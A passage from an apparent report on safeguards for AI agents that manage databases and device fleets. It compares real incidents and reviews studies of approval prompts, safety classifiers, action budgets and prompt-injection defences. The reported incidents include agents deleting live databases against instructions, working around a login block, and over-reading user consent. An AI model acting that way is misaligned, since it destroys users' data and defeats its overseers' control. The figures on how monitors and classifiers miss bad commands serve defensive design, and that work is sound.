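The table compares the four main cases with Guillemot's. It leaves out the Reddit case because the evidence is weak.

| Event | Narrower role | Volume limit | Approval enforced outside the agent | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, without write access to live data | Only if it counted records | Yes | Restored the data |
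| OpenClaw | Yes, with read-only access | Would have reduced the loss | Yes | Probably, from the trash |
| PocketOS | Yes, with a token only for web addresses | No, the agent deleted one volume | Only if the approver saw that the volume was live | Would have allowed a quick undo |
| Kiro | Yes, by Amazon's account | No, the agent deleted one environment | Probably | Might have shortened the outage |
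| Guillemot | Yes, with access only to a test folder | Yes, if it counted files | Doubtful, since the clean-up looked routine | Would have saved the files |

A narrower role would have prevented all five incidents, but it would have been much easier to define correctly in some cases than in others. Yue only wanted suggestions, so her agent didn't need to change anything. Lemkin's agent had to write to a database to build the app, which is why Replit had to create a second database. At PocketOS, someone would have had to know what the token could do, and Crane writes that nobody there did.

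Volume limits are the weakest of the four controls here, because one command can destroy a lot of data. A limit of ten deletions an hour would not have stopped PocketOS's agent, which deleted a single volume. A limit on a database therefore has to count the records removed rather than the commands run. A limit would have worked better in Yue's case, where a cap of 20 emails an hour would have left most of her inbox intact and given her time to reach the computer.

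Requiring approval would have worked best for Lemkin and Yue, who had both already told their agents to change nothing. It might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent later wrote that it had assumed only staging would be affected. If the agent had asked permission to delete "the staging volume", Crane might reasonably have agreed. Railway would have had to add from its own records that the volume held the live database. The system that will carry out the command, not the agent, should therefore describe the target in an approval request.

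In each of the five cases, at least one safeguard other than recoverable deletion could have protected the data, but in a slightly different version of the PocketOS case, only recoverable deletion would have. Suppose the agent's role allowed it to delete old volumes, it asked to delete just one, and Crane approved the wrong one because the request was misleading. The role, volume limit and approval would all have allowed the command.

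### Making deletion recoverable

Recoverable deletion, also called soft deletion, hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which an administrator can restore it. Unlike the other controls, it doesn't require anyone to predict which command will be a mistake.

The waiting period has to cover every way of deleting the data. Railway's 48-hour period didn't help Crane because it covered deletions made through the dashboard but not the API. The backups need the same protection, and an agent that can delete data shouldn't have permission to empty the trash, shorten the waiting period or delete the backups.

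The waiting period also has to be long enough for somebody to notice the deletion. Crane discovered the loss almost immediately, but under a 48-hour rule, a less obvious deletion at 5 p.m. on a Friday would become permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most office staff were back. A week would cover weekends and most public holidays, though it would mean storing unwanted data for longer.

Backups help after the waiting period has ended, but they don't all restore the same amount. Replit offers a daily copy of the live database and point-in-time recovery. Restoring the daily copy could lose up to a day's changes, while point-in-time recovery can return the database to a chosen moment within a set window. PocketOS's first restoration was missing three months of bookings. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that the agent's automatic checkpoints capture code, files, the conversation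 and connected databases, so a user who goes back to one may also lose useful changes made since.

Recovering deleted data doesn't undo the disruption that came before the recovery. PocketOS's customers still had a chaotic Saturday, and restoring a deleted environment at Amazon would have ended the interruption but not prevented it. Recovery also doesn't help with actions that reach other people. The Daily Star, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unsolicited messages after a software engineer, Chris Boyd, gave it access to his iMessage account. A limit on how many messages it could send would have helped him.

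### From databases to devices

Files on a wiped laptop can't be recovered from the device, which is what the owner wants if it was stolen. Many wipes are less urgent. When an organisation retires old laptops, it could lock them immediately and delay the wipe commands for a week, so that an employee whose laptop was listed by mistake can call the help desk. For devices in daily use, files can be kept recoverable by storing copies elsewhere, and an agent that can wipe laptops should have no access to those copies. Even with good backups, staff have to get each wiped machine working again, as at Stryker, whereas Railway had one customer's database to restore.

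None of these cases shows how often an agent would make such a mistake with a fleet. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells protection against such damage, and a count of failures doesn't give a failure rate without the number of tasks that went well. Most users in these cases were individuals or small firms without a second administrator. A company that requires approval for wipes through the API would have held a request like the one at PocketOS.

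The PocketOS case suggests that a fleet's volume limit should count the devices affected. One deletion request destroyed the records of many car-rental firms, and one change to a policy assigned to all devices can likewise affect 5,000 laptops. A limit that counts commands would count each of these as a single action. The device-management software should calculate how many devices a change will affect before it applies the limit.

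Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a small inbox, and a trial on 20 spare phones could be misleading in the same way. With an inventory of 5,000 devices, the agent might have to summarise its earlier instructions to make room for the list, and the summary could omit the rule about asking first. An organisation can test for this without risking any devices by giving the agent read-only access to the full inventory and checking whether it tries to send unapproved commands.

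## Research on approval prompts and action budgets

An approval requirement protects a fleet only if the person answering the request notices problems with it. Two experiments published in August 2026 suggest that people often miss them, even when they have few requests to judge. Other researchers have proposed budgets that limit the combined effects of an agent's actions, even if somebody approves a bad request. Most of this work used everyday errands, coding and simulated office tasks, so its results apply to device wipes and vehicles only by analogy.

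### A simulated day with an assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions while it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied the travel plans. Eleven were necessary, such as booking the ride the user had requested. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport, adding travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly about the trip, and reading the user's bank transactions and private messages.

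Participants controlled the assistant in one of three ways:

- **Approving everything:** 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- **Model review:** a language model had let eight actions through in advance and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the 44 people in this group.
- **Own rules:** 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

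In this study, rules set calmly in advance protected people less well than decisions made in the middle of a task, contrary to what one might expect.

| | Approving everything | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

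Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in the first two groups, and completion was also high among people with their own rules. The rules led to fewer prompts than approving everything, but the time saved was too small and uncertain to count as a reliable difference.

### How 133 of 148 actions got approval

The rules decided few cases in advance. The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. They faced 245 cases of overreach in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. The assistant therefore carried out 148 overreach actions.

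"Ask" is sensible when a category contains both wanted and unwanted actions. But both private-information actions were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category. As Yan points out, they did not know which actions their rule would later cover.

When the assistant asked for approval, people who set their own rules approved 66.8% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% for people asked to approve every action and 46.1% for people with model review. The people with their own rules also had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. Part of this gap could exist because cautious people who chose "never" no longer saw prompts. But that can't explain the overall result. Across all 245 cases, including those the rules blocked, the assistant carried out 60% of the overreach, compared with 40%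 when people were asked to approve every action.

Fatigue is an unlikely explanation too, since the people with rules answered fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Setting the rules may have already made them feel protected, but the study did not collect their reasons. Participants in all three groups reported a similar sense of control, so an administrator's confidence in an approval system is poor evidence that it works.

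In a fleet, approval prompts should therefore not replace limits. If a help-desk agent never needs to wipe a server, its role should exclude servers.

### Why only one difference survived correction

After adjustment for differences between the actions and their order, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Neither interval includes zero, so each difference looks reliable on its own.

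But Yan ran six tests in total. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 26%. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed arising by chance if the groups behaved alike. The Holm correction compensates for the number of tests by multiplying the smallest p-value by six, the next smallest by five, and so on.

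The corrected p-value was 0.0089 for rules compared with approving everything and 0.068 for rules compared with model review. Only the first is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If these were the two smallest of the six p-values, they were about 0.0015 and 0.014 before correction, so both would have passed as single tests. The results don't establish whether rules are worse than model review or work equally well.

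The study has other weaknesses. Participants could not lose real money or data, and a session took about 11 minutes. Yan first assigned people at random but later recruited 19 more only for the group with rules. The later recruitment does not seem to explain the result, because the gap compared with approving everything was larger, at 25 points, among the 94 people assigned at random.

The test of model review was also easy, because the model referred every case of overreach to a person. In real use, it would miss some. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't establish that setting the rules caused people to approve more. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients, might have worked better than four broad categories.

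Yan separately tested software that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. A device-management team can avoid this problem by naming the commands in its rules, since it already knows it wants to restrict wiping, retiring and deleting.

### How often people accept prompts at work

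Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither figure proves that users were careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless and users rejected exactly the other 3%, every decision would have been correct. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands.

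The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Some presumably preferred a different approach, but a plan at least describes the whole task in terms a person can judge. This supports presenting the reset of 200 tablets as one request with a clear summary rather than as 200 separate prompts. Ordinary code should then compare the list of tablets with the inventory.

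Many users had stopped answering prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. Interrupting the agent can work in a forty-minute coding session, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

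### A dangerous command among routine prompts

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model classifier allows or blocks commands in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

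Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that people stop reading prompts when they approve too many. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the result suggests that people and models tend to miss the same things. An organisation that has an AI agent advise its approvers, as Intune's Change Review Agent does, shouldn't count the agent and the approvers as two independent checks.

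These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and paid testers have less at stake than an administrator who is responsible for every erased laptop. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode themselves, so the difference could be partly due to the kind of work they were doing.

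In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. Anthropic found that in these misses it had usually recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which didn't clearly permit it to overwrite the shared history. Similarly, a technician who tells an agent to "sort out Anna's lost phone" hasn't clearly said whether it may wipe the phone.

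Two details of auto mode would suit a fleet. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. An approval screen could likewise show the device's own record before any justification the agent wrote. After the classifier refuses three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user, or stops the program if the agent is running unattended.

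Anthropic also reports that one of its internal agents tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Even so, the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given its own experiment, that advice makes sense only if the reviewer gets few requests and has time to read them.

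### A budget that a sub-agent can't enlarge

A volume limit has to hold after somebody has wrongly said yes, and it also has to hold when an agent passes work to others. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes giving each resource a cost between 0 and 1, according to how much damage could result from it, and each agent a ceiling on the total. Software outside the language model allows an action only if

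cost of the resource ≤ ceiling − amount already used.

If each phone wiped counts as 0.001 toward a ceiling of 0.02, an agent that may only wipe phones can wipe 20. After 15 wipes, it has used 0.015 and has 0.005 left.

The agent now hands the task to a sub-agent, which can act only on resources within the agent's own scope. The sub-agent's ceiling can't be higher than 0.02, and it starts with 0.015 already used, so it can wipe at most five phones. If the organisation sets its ceiling at 0.018, it can wipe three.

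Muruaga proves that this holds for a chain of any length. At each step the scope can't grow, the ceiling can't rise, and the amount used can't fall, so the set of resources within reach can't grow from one agent to the next. The proof depends on passing on the amount used, because a sub-agent that started again from zero would be allowed 20 more wipes.

The theorem covers only a single line of delegation. If the agent created four sub-agents at once, each could inherit the same 0.015 and wipe five phones, for 20 more wipes. To prevent this, all of them need to draw on one shared counter. Budgets also start with a session, so an agent that opened a new session for every support ticket might get a new allowance each time. Fleet operators should also count wipes per day across all sessions.

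How much of this budget an action uses depends on the phone, not the command, so restarting a phone would use as much as wiping it. Muruaga partly solves this with a separate limit on irreversible effects.

Under the proposal, the software also determines which actions need approval. It scores each action from 0 to 1 for irreversibility, reach and sensitivity of data, multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the approval threshold is 0.5. Wiping one phone might score 1 for irreversibility, almost 0 for reach and 0.5 for sensitivity, a total of about 0.6, so it would need approval. Locking all 5,000 devices might score 0.1, 1 and 0, a total of 0.35, so it would go ahead without approval. Any weighted sum lets a low score on one measure offset a high score on another, so an organisation should also require approval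 for any action that affects more than a certain number of devices, whatever its total score.

Each approval is a single-use token tied to the exact action, its target and the session. An agent approved to wipe one phone therefore can't use the token to wipe another. Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether Intune has this protection.

The evidence for the budget itself is limited because most of the paper's 3,154 test cases examined other controls, such as blocking an agent from sending data outside the organisation after reading confidential files. The total includes 99 scenarios that Muruaga ran with chains of two to eight steps, all of which produced the expected result, and a separate test in which the software enforced a budget of two transfers by blocking the third. The tests used synthetic tasks, and nobody has checked the proofs by machine.

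A budget can't reliably stop attacks that need only one harmful action within the agent's permissions. In one benchmark, 60.4% of such attacks still succeeded. The agent limited to 20 wipes could also wipe the wrong phone on its first attempt.

### Limits learned from past tasks in RATION

Setting a limit by hand is hard when tasks vary. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) derives limits partly from the user's request and partly from how comparable past tasks went.

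Before the agent starts, a language model extracts firm limits from the request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum amount per payment or a cap of three emails. It also matches the request to a category of earlier tasks. The system uses those tasks to list the tools agents normally used and to set thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. It sets each threshold so that 95% of past runs stayed below it.

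Ordinary code then checks each action and blocks any that breaks a firm limit or uses a tool outside the list. If an action would exceed one of the thresholds, the code holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises that threshold by half.

Those rising thresholds are a weak defence against a persistent agent. A threshold that starts at ten changes rises to 15, then 22.5, and passes 5,000 after 16 interventions. Without a firm limit, an agent that ignored every warning could eventually wipe a whole fleet. The instruction "wipe this one phone" would give a firm limit of one, but "clean up the old devices" contains no number to extract. Du and colleagues suggest that interactive systems could refer a held action to the user, and a fleet would need this for wipes.

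If future tasks resemble past ones, each threshold would also interrupt about 5% of normal runs, and the three together would interrupt between 5% and 15%.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in material the agent reads. On the hardest, DTap, RATION reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it reduced the share to 1.4% or less. Under attack on DTap, agents completed 69.1% of their users' tasks with RATION, compared with 65.7% without protection.

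The team then switched the controls on one at a time. The results for DTap's telecommunications tasks and for AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, show how much each added:

| Controls in use | Successful attacks, DTap telecommunications | Successful attacks, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also totals from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
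| Also the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 1.4% |

Limits on single actions accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. Counting totals helped a lot on AgentDyn but only a little in telecommunications. The thresholds from past runs stopped no further attacks in telecommunications, and on AgentDyn they lowered the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. An organisation with little time should therefore set narrow roles and firm limits before trying to learn normal behaviour from its logs.

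Cumulative limits can also catch overreach when there is no attacker. In one test, a web address the user had asked for returned a "not found" error. Unprotected agents responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses nobody had mentioned, while agents with RATION did so in none. PocketOS's agent made a similar mistake when it ran into a login problem and looked for a way around it.

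The attack success rate on the telecommunications tasks rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7% when attackers knew how RATION worked, mostly because they tampered with the descriptions of the agent's tools. The rate fell to 1.2% when the team restored the trusted descriptions before each run. These figures don't measure how many targets a successful attack affected, which is what a fleet's budget is meant to limit.

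### Permission tiers proposed for Kubernetes

Podala Narasimha proposes a simpler scheme in which an agent's freedom depends on where it is working as well as on what it does:

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
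| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

A device-management team could treat spare laptops as development, a trial group's devices as staging, and everyone else's devices as the live systems. The ban on deletion would suit laptops that the inventory lists as in daily use, but not lost phones, which are live devices that somebody needs to erase.

The proposal adds budgets that limit how many changes the agent can make in a given period, and a circuit breaker that stops the agent and hands the problem to a person. The breaker trips after repeated failed repairs of the same item, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. For example, if an agent has restarted a laptop three times and it still won't connect, a fourth restart is unlikely to help. The breaker needs only a record of what the agent has already tried, not an estimate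 of risk.

Podala Narasimha has not measured any of this, so the tiers and the circuit breaker remain proposals. Malik and colleagues on Microsoft's network team offer some evidence from real use of a similar approach. They report that in eight months their system detected 47 attempts to gain extra permissions and blocked them all, and that it wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. Their agents can't start a request that needs several approvers. These are again the company's own figures, and they can't include attempts that nobody detected.

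### An illustrative permission table

The table below is an example for an agent that serves 5,000 devices and 800 vehicles. The role names and numbers are invented, and the numbers are untested starting points for discussion.

| Action | Role and scope | Volume limit | Approver | Timeout rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read locations | Location Reader: the device or vehicle named in an open ticket or crash alert | One per ticket and 30 a day; crash alerts don't count | None within the limit; the privacy officer above it | A request to exceed the limit lapses after four hours |
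| Wipe one lost phone | Lost Phone Requester: phones registered to the person who reported the loss | One per ticket and ten a day across all agents | A technician on duty who didn't make the request | Alert a second technician after 15 minutes; lapse after 24 hours, with the phone still locked |
| Wipe 200 tablets | Reset Planner: tablets that the inventory lists for reset | The 200 serial numbers on the approved list, at 50 an hour | The device manager and the head of the department that uses the tablets | Lapse after three working days, with no tablet wiped |
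| Escalate a suspected crash | Crash Alerter: all 800 vehicles, without permission to close an alert | None; bring in more reviewers if alerts surge | None to raise the alert; the manager on duty decides whether to call an ambulance | Call a second manager after one minute and a staffed control room after two; the control room then decides |
| Immobilise a vehicle | Theft Requester: a vehicle that someone has reported stolen | One per theft report and two a day | The fleet manager, while watching the vehicle live | Lapse after five minutes, with the vehicle still working |

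The agent's role lets it request the wipes and the immobiliser command, but not send those commands. It can lock a lost phone immediately, under the same limit of one per ticket. An organisation that prefers the stricter rule of Microsoft's network team would have the agent draft the tablet reset and a technician submit it.

Unanswered requests lapse, except for crash alerts, which move to the next person. An approved immobilisation should also expire within five minutes if it hasn't reached the vehicle, so that a command waiting for a mobile signal can't take effect hours later. The device in the vehicle still has to check that the vehicle is stopped in a safe place.

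At 50 tablets an hour, the reset takes four hours, so a teacher whose tablet is wiped by mistake has time to report it before the reset finishes. The reset has its own limit, so nobody has to raise the daily limit of ten for it.

If people lose 100 of the 5,000 devices a year, technicians will have to approve or reject about two wipe requests a week, far fewer than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. But people in Yan's study approved more overreach with fewer prompts, so having few requests doesn't guarantee careful decisions. The organisation can test whether technicians are careful by occasionally requesting a wipe of a spare phone with an obviously wrong owner. Even if technicians reject 20 of these requests in a row, they could be missing up to about 14% of bad requests.

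If every approver accepted every request on the day of a tablet reset, the agent could wipe 210 devices (4.2% of the fleet) and immobilise two vehicles. This assumes that the server enforces the limits with one shared count and that neither the agent nor any single approver can raise them.
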